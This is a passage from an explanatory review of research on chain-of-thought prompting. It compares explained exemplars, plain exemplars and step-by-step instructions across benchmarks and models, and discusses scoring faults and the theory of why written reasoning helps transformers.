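| Gain on all other questions, points | about 2 | about 2 |
| Share of the total gain from questions with the sign | 57% | 89% |

According to the paper's introduction, questions with an equals sign account for "as much as 95%" of the gain on MMLU. That is close to the figure for Llama 3.1 70B, but the share ranged from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B. The sign often appears only in the model's reasoning, so it isn't a reliable way to predict which questions will benefit. It does help explain why a subject like business gained, since many business questions involve sums.

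### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues then asked which part of a mathematics or logic problem the reasoning helps with. They split each problem into planning, or turning the question into a formal statement, and execution, or working out the answer from that statement. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney's count of 48 people is 20% too high. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives the actual number, 40.

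For mathematics, the plan was a short Python program, and for logic, it was a list of formal statements. The model wrote the plan, then either answered at once or worked through the plan step by step. In a third version, a separate program executed the plan. All the prompts contained exemplars, so the first and fourth rows below form a comparison A. The figures are averages over four models: Mistral 7B, two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4o mini. ContextHub and FOLIO are sets of logic problems, and GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers.

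| Accuracy, % | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (easier deductions) | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exemplars | 26.1 | 8.1 | 44.1 | 62.3 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 27.9 | 10.4 | 52.8 | 60.8 |
| Plan, then step-by-step solution | 77.6 | 38.1 | 60.8 | 63.4 |
| Explained exemplars | 83.2 | 38.2 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| Plan, then separate program | 81.3 | 60.1 | 83.9 | 58.9 |

On GSM8K, a plan alone added less than 2 points, and working through it step by step added another 50. Most of the benefit in mathematics therefore came from doing the calculations and keeping track of the results. On ContextHub, the plan alone produced half the gain.

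The researchers call chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a program that solves such problems. This description fits the results on GSM8K-Hard and ContextHub, where the separate program was about 22 points better. It fits GSM8K and FOLIO less well. The numbers in GSM8K are small enough that models seldom need a calculator. On FOLIO, between 17% and 47% of the plans, depending on the model, contained errors that stopped the program from running, and the researchers replaced those answers with random guesses.

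### Comparisons A and B from the same study

Ten of the models were also tested on many of the datasets using exemplars with and without explanations. Sprague and colleagues concluded that exemplars had little effect on which tasks benefit. Their published scores allow all three comparisons on the same models, and the results are averaged here. MATH contains competition problems, and LSAT is the US law-school admission test. In team allocation, the model reads a story and decides who should do which job. Only nine models have scores for this task.

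| Change in accuracy, points | C (no exemplars) | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +55.3 | +54.9 | +0.6 |
| MATH | +28.1 | +27.2 | 0.0 |
| ContextHub (easier deductions) | +12.5 | +22.0 | +11.9 |
| Team allocation | −5.1 | +10.0 | +12.1 |
| MMLU | +3.3 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −1.7 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | −1.5 | −3.6 | −2.1 |

In mathematics, explained exemplars were far better than plain ones but no better than an instruction to reason. In team allocation, reasoning lowered accuracy when the prompt had no exemplars, but explained exemplars beat plain ones by 10 points. The effect of reasoning without exemplars can therefore be a poor guide to whether explained exemplars will beat plain ones. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the last step of team allocation is easier to show in a worked example than to describe in an instruction. The same may be true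 of ContextHub, where the model has to choose between "true", "false" and "neither".

### Six sets of questions outside mathematics

A smaller study, *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit and colleagues, 2024), covered only tasks outside mathematics. It tested direct answering and nine reasoning instructions on six models available in early 2023, using 33 questions from each of six datasets on common sense, science and medicine. The prompts contained no exemplars, so this is comparison C again. To combine questions with different numbers of options, the study scored answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for all correct.

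GPT-4's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when the prompt ended with an instruction to work through the question in steps and make sure the answer was right. Averaged over all six models, the same instruction raised the score only from 0.49 to 0.53. The instruction with the highest average score, 0.54, told the model to rephrase the question first. Asking the model to criticise its own answer gave an average of 0.49, no better than answering directly. Having it write a dialogue between a professor and a student gave 0.47.

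Hebenstreit and colleagues conclude that reasoning instructions significantly improve performance. That is plausible for GPT-4, but the average gains are small, and the best of nine instructions will score well partly by chance. The 95% intervals for direct answering and the best instruction also overlap slightly, although this is not a strict test because every prompt was tested on the same questions. The direct prompt contained only the question and its options, with no instruction to skip the reasoning. If GPT-4 sometimes reasoned anyway, the study understates its gain from reasoning.

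### When the model has to find a rule

Reasoning before answering makes answers worse on some tasks. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets that require the model to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new case. In one puzzle, the rule is to keep everything after the first zero, so [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] becomes [53, 73] and [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] becomes [22].

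Every prompt contained plain exemplars. Only the instruction changed, asking for either an immediate answer or reasoning first, so this is comparison C with exemplars present. Direct answers were right about 30% of the time and answers after reasoning about 25%. On MiniARC, a set of small grid puzzles, all 16 models did worse when they reasoned, and the average fell from 17.1% to 10.4%. Two reasoning prompts that were more elaborate scored 8 and 10 points below direct answers across the nine datasets. On the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of exemplars, from 3 to 15, the gap between direct answers and reasoning widened as they added more.

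Zheng and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that models are bad at putting the rule into words. When Llama-3.1-405B had to continue the pattern above for [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93], it described a rule about numbers that are smaller than the one before. The program it wrote for this rule would have returned [89, 21, 53, 40]. But it gave the right answer, [53, 40, 93], so it had evidently picked up the pattern without being able to state it. Among the list puzzles that models answered correctly after reasoning, a wrong stated rule with a right direct answer was 7.5 times as common as the reverse.

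The second cause is the distance between the exemplars and the answer. Reasoning separates them by several hundred words, which may weaken the influence of the pattern. To test this, the researchers had models recite Shakespeare sonnets or count down from a number before answering, and accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. When they moved a model's own reasoning to the top of the prompt, ahead of the exemplars, accuracy recovered substantially but stayed below that of direct answers. Distance can't be the whole cause, because on two of the datasets the filler reduced accuracy less than real reasoning did.

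Three reasoning models had the same problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, almost the same as the 26.5% that DeepSeek-V3 got by answering directly with about a thirteenth as many tokens. o1-mini scored 18.7% and QwQ-32B scored 13.5%.

These results also qualify the survey's finding about symbolic tasks. Sprague and colleagues' definition of symbolic tasks includes puzzles that a program can solve, and they count SCAN, one of Zheng and colleagues' nine datasets, as symbolic. Reasoning seems to help when the model knows the procedure and has to carry it out, but to hurt when the model has to guess the procedure from examples. None of the prompts contained exemplars with explanations. An explanation that named the rule would reveal most of the solution, so a loss on comparison C here does not imply a loss on comparison A.

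### When thinking also hurts people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for harmful cases in psychology. They took six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words, and gave models versions of them with and without an instruction to reason. This too is comparison C. On three of the tasks, most or all of the models did worse with reasoning:

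- Artificial grammar: the model sees 15 made-up words that follow hidden rules of spelling and judges whether a new one belongs with them.
- Faces: it sees a photorealistic face and picks the same person from five images, all of which fit the same verbal description.
- Exceptions: it learns to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicts the group for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identifies every vehicle.

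The table shows results for the three models that did all of these tasks, first answering directly and then after reasoning.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar, % correct | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
| Faces, % correct | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Exceptions, passes needed to learn the list | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

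The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of 36.3 points on artificial grammar, compares GPT-4o answering directly with the reasoning model o1-preview. GPT-4o's own drop of 23 points is the fairer measure.

Liu and colleagues think that language limits people and models in the same way, because words capture broad, simple rules well but record fine visual detail and arbitrary exceptions poorly. The vehicles task fits this account closely. With reasoning, GPT-4o levelled off at about eight vehicles out of ten, the number that the simple rule gets right, even though the correct labels for all ten were already in its prompt. When the researchers firmly told it to match licence plates, it did as well with reasoning as without. The problem was therefore the kind of reasoning the model used, and an explained exemplar might also have corrected it, though nobody tested that.

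On the other three tasks, reasoning affected models differently from people. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true get worse at noticing the contradiction, but reasoning improved GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of such pairs, probably because its training data included a lot of formal logic. Reasoning mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features, which overload human memory but fit easily in a prompt. It made no clear difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water.

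Liu and colleagues checked whether the psychological literature was a useful guide by comparing their 50 results with random draws of 50 from 378 of Sprague and colleagues' comparisons. None of the 100,000 draws had as large an average loss. The method is good at finding failures, but because the researchers looked for them, it can't show how common they are.

### What pooling can hide

Researchers often compare chains of thought with direct answers to promote a reasoning method, and they may not publish results that show no gain. Sprague and colleagues report no test for this publication bias, but their own experiments offer a rough check. If bias had inflated the published gains, the gains in their experiments should have been smaller. In mathematics their gain was larger, 27.6 points against 12.3 in the published results, although the models and datasets differed.

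Faulty scoring is easier to find, and it could explain all of Llama 3.1 70B's 10.5-point gain on GSM8K in comparison B. The model scored 85.6% with the step-by-step instruction and 96.1% with explained exemplars, but the scoring program found no answer in 10.5% of the replies to the instruction, compared with almost none of the replies to the exemplars. Without this model, the average for B on GSM8K changes from +0.6 to −0.5.

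The results are stranger for GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions that the study counts as mathematical. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28%, about the same as guessing, and Llama 2 7B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, scored highest. Something probably went wrong with the answer key or the scoring. Leaving GPQA out would raise the average gain for mathematical tasks from 27.6 points to 36.8.

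Llama 2 7B also distorts the CommonsenseQA row. It scored below 20% with either kind of exemplar, but about 50% without any. Excluding it changes the average on comparison B from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 2.3. One faulty run can thus change the sign of an average over ten or more models, at least where the effect is small. The gains in mathematics are too large for one run to reverse, but small losses, like those on LSAT reading comprehension or e-SNLI, need checking model by model.

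### Evidence from 2026

Several studies from 2026 extend these findings to reasoning models, most of them testing one kind of task. All of them concern how much a model reasons, so they are closest to comparison C. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests skills that depend on individual letters, such as recognising palindromes. Given four exemplars, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% with reasoning off and 88.6% with it on. The scoring program could read every answer, so formatting errors don't explain the drop. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way.

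*BrainBench* (2026) reports mixed results on common-sense questions. Extra reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker means when the literal reading is misleading. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and simple physics, where the model sometimes changed a correct first answer to a wrong one.

Accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that capping the length of the reasoning reduced errors on questions about what other people believe or intend. This suggests that the extra reasoning caused some of the errors, and that accuracy doesn't fall only because models write more when a question is hard.

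## Repeat trials on newer models

In 2022, PaLM 540B scored 39 points higher on GSM8K when the examples in its prompt included explanations than when they gave only answers. In later trials this gain has ranged from 4 to 55 points, depending largely on whether the answer-only examples stopped the model from writing out its reasoning. In mathematics, explained examples have lost most of their advantage over an instruction to think step by step, because newer models reason well without examples. With reasoning models, examples sometimes lower accuracy, though researchers disagree about how often.

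### A scoring fault on GSM8K

In June 2025, Cheng and colleagues ran a broad test of comparison B on open models from four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion weights), LLaMA3 (1 to 70 billion), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) and Ministral-8B. The models answered all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and 5,000 harder ones from MATH. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and use a typesetting command to box its final answer. Some prompts also contained exemplars.

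The exemplars seemed to help at first because they reduced scoring errors. The team used OpenCompass, a common testing toolkit, which took the last number in the output as the answer to a GSM8K problem. If a model gave a correct boxed answer of 18 and then added that this was the total for 7 days, OpenCompass would take 7 as the answer and mark it wrong. This happened less often with exemplars because each one ended with "So the answer is" and a number, and the models copied that ending.

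When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the number in the box, the instruction alone scored higher than any prompt with exemplars. This comparison was unfair because they had corrected only the scores for prompts without exemplars. In later tests they corrected all the scores, and exemplars still gave strong models almost no advantage.

They also checked how much of an exemplar the models needed to pick up the format. Still using the old scoring, they replaced the exemplars' questions with "xxx", then the reasoning as well, and finally the closing phrase. Scores fell at each step. Exemplars with only the closing phrase left still gave part of the benefit, although they contained no reasoning. With everything replaced, scores returned to the level of the instruction alone.

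### Which models still gained

For the corrected tests, Cheng and colleagues drew eight exemplars from each dataset's training problems. They chose these in several ways, including at random, by similarity to the test question, and by number of steps, a method Fu and colleagues had found very useful in 2022. Most of these prompts did no better than the instruction alone, and some did worse. Changing the number of exemplars had little effect on the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. The few gains on GSM8K were about 0.2 points, or three problems out of 1,319, and on MATH almost every prompt with exemplars scored lower than the instruction alone.

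Three weaker models did improve noticeably with exemplars: LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B. Size doesn't explain which models benefit. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without exemplars, while Qwen-7B, an older model with almost five times as many weights, did better with them. Cheng and colleagues suspect that newer models were trained on so much step-by-step reasoning that a few more examples add nothing. This would also explain why their results differ from those of Fu and colleagues, who tested models from 2022.

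Cheng and colleagues tested whether the usual exemplars were too easy by replacing their explanations with ones written by stronger models, either Qwen2.5-Max or the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's explanations were so long that the researchers used at most four. On Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights, the new exemplars generally did better than the traditional ones. They mostly did not beat the instruction alone, but they did in a few cases, such as when Qwen2.5-72B received six of Qwen2.5-Max's solutions to MATH problems.

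### Do strong models ignore exemplars?

The researchers then damaged all three kinds of exemplar by replacing half of the text with "XXX", shuffling the words, or replacing every word with "XXX". Most of these changes barely affected the Qwen2.5 models, and the 72-billion-weight model sometimes did slightly better with half of the text missing. Under the old scoring, a prompt full of "xxx" had lost the whole benefit of exemplars. Under the corrected scoring, even intact exemplars gave little benefit, which supports the view that exemplars had mainly shown these models where to put the answer.

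Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore exemplars. As further evidence, they found that Qwen2.5-7B's attention weights, which control how much each earlier piece of text influences the next, were low across the exemplars.

Their own error counts suggest that "ignore" is too strong. On GSM8K, LLaMA3.1-8B made almost the same number of errors with eight exemplars as without, but often on different problems. It missed 91 problems both times, 92 only without exemplars and 91 only with them. The exemplars therefore changed whether the answer was correct on 183 problems. The model may still not have learned anything from them, because any extra text can change the output of greedy decoding.

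Each score comes from a single run, and the trial tested only open models on mathematics. In 2026, Dhaini and colleagues found that examples with explanations still beat the instruction by 5 to 11 points on two classification tasks, detecting sarcasm and evaluating Boolean formulas.

### The instruction on commercial models

If newer models reason anyway, telling them to do so should matter less too. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight commercial models, using the 198 PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The prompts contained no exemplars, so this is comparison C. Each model answered every question 25 times when told to answer directly, without explanation or thinking, and 25 times when told to "Think step by step."

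All five ordinary models scored higher on average with the instruction. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.7 and GPT-4o-mini 4.4, though the last gain was not statistically significant. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell in between.

Meincke and colleagues also measured reliability by counting the questions that a model got right in all 25 runs. With the instruction, this count rose by 20 questions (10.1 percentage points) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell by 34 questions (17.2 percentage points) for Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though that model's average accuracy went up.

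A model can improve on average and still become less reliable, because a small chance of error adds up over 25 attempts. If the chance of a correct answer is p each time, the chance of 25 correct answers in a row is p²⁵, which is 78% when p is 0.99 but only 28% when p is 0.95. Reasoning may help with hard questions while introducing occasional errors on easy ones, which would reduce the number of perfect records.

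The three reasoning models gained little or nothing. The average score rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the number of questions Gemini got right every time fell by 26. The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer to respond, typically an extra 10 to 20 seconds. The non-reasoning models took 35% to 600% longer, an extra 5 to 15 seconds.

Even the gains for ordinary models overstate what most users would get by adding the phrase. Meincke and colleagues also ran the questions with no instruction about reasoning or format, and many of the models reasoned step by step anyway. Much of the measured gain therefore came from comparing the phrase with a prompt that forbade reasoning, which few users would write.

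### Advice from developers

Developers of reasoning models have gone further and warned against exemplars. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the model, contains the best-known warning. It states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance, and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format. If exemplars mainly convey a format, as Cheng and colleagues found, a sentence describing the format can replace them.

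The paper lists the warning among the model's limitations and gives no figures for it. DeepSeek still used three exemplars for one reading test, DROP, according to the paper's results table.

The version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also argues that copying human-written reasoning keeps a model from discovering better methods of its own. The researchers trained an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without human-written solutions, rewarding it for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that a model can learn to reason without copying human explanations, but not that human-written explanations in a prompt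 would hold the finished model back.

*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models also advises against chain-of-thought prompts. That advice could refer to step-by-step instructions, explained exemplars or both, and the two can have different effects. Developers' advice is a reasonable starting point for users, but it is not a controlled trial.

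### When similar solved problems mislead

Haonan Wang's team in Singapore (not either of the Wang teams from 2022) tried to give exemplars the best possible chance of helping reasoning models. They took long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 from a collection of 114,000, choosing the problems most similar to each test question. They tested three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights and two "distilled" models with 7 and 32 billion. DeepSeek had made the distilled models by training smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's output, so they had already learned from this same style of reasoning.

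Adding exemplars lowered accuracy for all five models. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one exemplar and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one exemplar and by 4 to 8 with three.

Wang and colleagues read the outputs and identified two causes. Sometimes the model treated the new problem as if it were the exemplar and copied its steps, and sometimes it failed to transfer a useful method. One exemplar handled a ban on adjacent pairs by listing all the pairs. In the new problem, people chose chairs in a row so that nobody had neighbours on both sides, which rules out three consecutive occupied chairs. The model applied the exemplar's stricter rule and ruled out any two adjacent people.

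Their example of copying is less convincing. The problem asks about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. After an exemplar that split the same digits into two groups with sums of about 18, the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a mistake. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must be even because all eight digits add up to 36, and it can't exceed 26 − 10 = 16, so it must be zero. The model may still have reached this conclusion for a bad reason, or missed the requirement that the last digit be even.

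The team then designed a way to use exemplars without letting the model copy them. The model compares the exemplar's question with the new one, works out which techniques carry over, and solves the new problem without seeing the exemplar's solution. In an extended version, the model also checks and revises its reasoning. The table compares the extended version with using no exemplars, and with a vote over 32 answers produced without exemplars, which needs about as many model calls as the extended version.

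| Accuracy, % | AIME 2025: no exemplars | Extended method | Vote of 32 | GPQA: no exemplars | Extended method | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 42.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 50.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 39.0 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

The method turned a loss into a gain, but the vote, which uses no exemplars, did slightly better on AIME for every model. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra computation. The basic version without revision also raised the AIME score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, from 34% to 48%.

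### A trial with the opposite result

A few months earlier, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had reported that prompting still helps reasoning models. The study tested five distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights and two community-built reasoning models on six sets of mathematics problems. Each model received a problem alone, with "Let's think step by step", or after five examples with explanations. The two prompting methods gave better results than the problem alone in 72% of cases.

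The distilled models differ in a way the averages don't show, so the table separates them. DeepSeek built four of them from Qwen models and one, with 8 billion weights, from Llama. ASDiv contains simple word problems, and AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

| Accuracy, % | Four Qwen-based models: bare problem | Instruction | Five exemplars | Llama-based model: bare problem | Instruction | Five exemplars |
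|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51.8 | 69.2 | 71.4 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| ASDiv | 58.5 | 71.8 | 81.5 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 81.7 |
| SAT mathematics | 70.3 | 80.5 | 94.6 | 65.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 |
| MATH | 30.4 | 60.2 | 68.4 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 66.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 15.6 | 41.3 | 56.3 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 25.8 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 23.3 |

Exemplars gave the Qwen-based models large gains but lowered the Llama-based model's accuracy on four of the six sets. A likely reason is the wording of the bare prompt. For the Qwen-based models, it was "Question:", the problem and "Answer:". Many responses on MATH contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, so "Answer:" seems to have led the models to answer at once. The Llama-based model's prompt used "User:" and "Assistant:", which is closer to ordinary conversation. With the bare prompt, it got 36.7% on AIME, while the 32-billion-parameter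 Qwen-based model got 10%.

A result from another trial also suggests that the bare prompts were faulty. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 6.7% on AIME 2024 in this trial, but 42% on AIME 2025 without exemplars in the trial by Wang and colleagues. The two exams probably don't differ enough in difficulty to explain that gap.

Ge and colleagues instead attribute the gains to less overthinking. They counted expressions of doubt such as "Wait" and found that the 32-billion-weight model averaged 414 per AIME problem with the bare prompt. With five exemplars, the average fell to under 3 and accuracy rose from 10% to 43.3%. But hundreds of "Waits" in one response may mean that the model was stuck in a loop, a common problem with greedy decoding, which they used throughout. If so, a better prompt or some randomness in decoding might also have fixed the problem.

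The two teams also used very different exemplars. Ge and colleagues used short solutions in the style of 2022, including the ones Wei and colleagues wrote for GSM8K. On MATH, most of the correct responses had about 100 tokens of reasoning, like the exemplars. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1's long solutions to similar problems. But both trials found that one exemplar was better than three. For the 32-billion-weight model on AIME 2024, Ge and colleagues report 56.7% with one exemplar, 30.0% with three and 43.3% with five. The test has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points and the exact order of these scores means little.

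Overall, the trials do not show that explained exemplars improve a reasoning model that already works properly. When the prompt without exemplars produced reasonable scores, adding exemplars usually lowered them.

### From 16 exemplars to 128

Newer models accept much longer prompts, with room for over a hundred explained exemplars. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts of this size on eight open models, half of them reasoning models. They used the solutions supplied with GSM8K, MATH and DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective stories.

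Adding exemplars in mathematics steadily improved the reasoning models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 itself. The others had unstable results, and Llama-3.3-70B sometimes got worse. Chung and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in a follow-up. These are the results on the geometry and number-theory parts of MATH and on DetectiveQA, with the exemplars in their original order:

| Accuracy, % | GPT-5.2, 16 exemplars | GPT-5.2, 128 exemplars | Qwen3-14B, 16 exemplars | Qwen3-14B, 128 exemplars |
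|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 76.0 | 75.8 | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Number theory | 89.6 | 91.5 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| DetectiveQA | 80.5 | 85.7 | 76.0 | 72.7 |

With more exemplars, Qwen3-14B improved in mathematics but did worse on the detective stories. GPT-5.2 improved on the detective stories and slightly in number theory, but not in geometry. These scores start at 16 exemplars, so they don't show whether 128 are better than none, and they don't contradict DeepSeek's warning about few-shot prompts.

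To test whether the explanations mattered, Chung and colleagues kept all the geometry questions and answers but replaced every exemplar's explanation with the one from the first exemplar. With 16 exemplars, this made no real difference. With 128, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 67.0% to 65.8% and Qwen3-14B's from 73.1% to 70.6%. The researchers call these drops clear, but the scores are consistent with a test of 479 problems, in which case the drops would be 6 and 12 problems.

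Most of Qwen3-8B's improvement did not depend on matching explanations. Going from 16 exemplars to 128 added 9.4 points with matching explanations and 8.1 points with a single explanation repeated. For Qwen3-14B, the gains were 6.9 and 3.6 points, so matching explanations accounted for about half of the improvement. The rest could have come from the additional questions and answers.

Chung and colleagues also compared the supplied solutions (human-written for GSM8K and MATH) with each model's own chains of thought. The models did better with their own, even when some of these ended in a wrong answer. A weaker model's own solutions also helped it more than those written by a stronger model. The researchers suggest that a model can follow reasoning more easily when it resembles what it would have written. The advantage was smaller for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B, so who wrote the reasoning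 may matter less as models improve.

A finding by Chung and colleagues helps explain the losses in the trial by Wang and colleagues. Choosing exemplars that resembled each test question raised accuracy on a simple classification task but lowered it on geometry, number theory and detective stories. The most similar exemplars did worse than the least similar ones. Two problems can share most of their words but need different methods, so a search for similar questions may have selected the most misleading exemplars.

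### The order of the exemplars

The order of explained exemplars also had a large effect, which grew as Chung and colleagues added more of them. They suspected that abrupt changes of topic were to blame. To measure these, they converted each exemplar into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that an ordered set of exemplars traces a path through space. If vᵢ is the step from one exemplar to the next, the turn between two steps is

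θᵢ = arccos[ (vᵢ · vᵢ₊₁) / (|vᵢ| |vᵢ₊₁|) ].

The angle is zero when the path continues straight and 180 degrees when it doubles back. The path's total curvature is the sum of these angles. Across three kinds of mathematics problem, orders with less curvature tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55 between curvature and accuracy.

They then put the same exemplars in a smooth order and a jerky one, keeping related exemplars near each other in both. With 16 geometry exemplars, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with the smooth order and 72.7% with the jerky one. With 128 exemplars, the difference was only 0.6 points. The gap of almost 8 points with 16 exemplars is larger than many of the differences that researchers have attributed to the explanations or to who wrote them.

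### Where exemplars supply missing information

The clearest recent gains come from tasks where the exemplars contain information the model lacks. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted Alzheimer's disease and related dementias from medical histories. The score was the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Models averaged 0.552 with no help, 0.563 with a step-by-step instruction and 0.648 with explained exemplars.

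In this repeat of comparison B, the prompts with exemplars clearly did better. The exemplars also changed what the models discussed. With the instruction alone, Qwen3-8B concentrated on general risks such as high blood pressure and diabetes, and mentioned delirium or other neurological signs in 13% of cases. With exemplars, it mentioned neurological signs in 80%. Without a test of plain exemplars, it isn't certain that the explanations caused the improvement, since the diagnoses in the exemplars could have helped too. Even with exemplars, the score was too low for a useful diagnosis.

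Plain exemplars can still make a large difference to much newer models. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on naming the word two steps to the right on a graph. The models ran with reasoning off or set to low, and the prompt told them to complete the pattern without explaining. Accuracy rose substantially between 0 and 32 exemplars, and GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right with 32. The models had to work out the rule from the exemplars because the instruction did not state it, whereas a GSM8K problem already contains everything a capable model needs.

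## Theories of why explanations help

Examples with explanations could help a model in two ways. They can get it to write out steps, which lets it do more computation before it answers, and they can show it which task to do. An instruction to reason step by step provides only the extra computation. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) makes a similar distinction between pairs such as 2 → 4 and 3 → 9, which show a model that it should square numbers, and a written-out calculation, which guides it to the answer. Researchers have developed separate mathematical theories of these two benefits, and the theories differ on when explanations are worth including.

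### What a model can compute in one pass

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can process all the words at once, but it needs the output of the layer below it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it performs 32 sequential steps before it produces the next word, regardless of the question's length.

TC⁰ is a class of problems that need only a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), almost all known results put transformers that answer immediately inside this class. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists several problems that probably lie outside it, such as solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. The proofs assume that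 TC⁰ is smaller than certain other classes, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

Written steps get around the limit. Each word that a model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so an intermediate result goes back to the bottom of the stack and the model can build on it. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds for an input of n words:

| Steps written before the answer | What the model can solve |
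|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, with no known problem that benefits |
| About n | Any problem that requires tracking which of a fixed number of states a system is in |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

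Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for arithmetic. To evaluate long expressions in one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would have to grow faster than any power of the expression's length. A five-layer transformer of constant size can evaluate them if it writes out the working. In their experiments on these and other tasks, models that answered directly were mostly less than 60% accurate, while models that wrote steps learned the full solutions. However, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) points out that the models that wrote steps could handle only up to 18 numbers after training on expressions with up to 15.

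### Keeping track of five objects

Suppose five objects stand in the order A B C D E, and a list of moves rearranges them. A model that writes steps can record the order after each move:

1. Swap the first and third: C B A D E.
2. Move the first to the end: B A D E C.
3. Swap the second and fifth: B C D E A.

Each line depends only on the line before it and one move, so a single pass is enough to produce it. To answer without writing anything, a model could merge neighbouring moves in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 moves. Longer lists need more rounds, but the model has a fixed number of layers. If the usual conjecture is right, no shortcut lets a fixed number of layers handle lists of any length.

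Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing among five options. With steps, the models solved it well.

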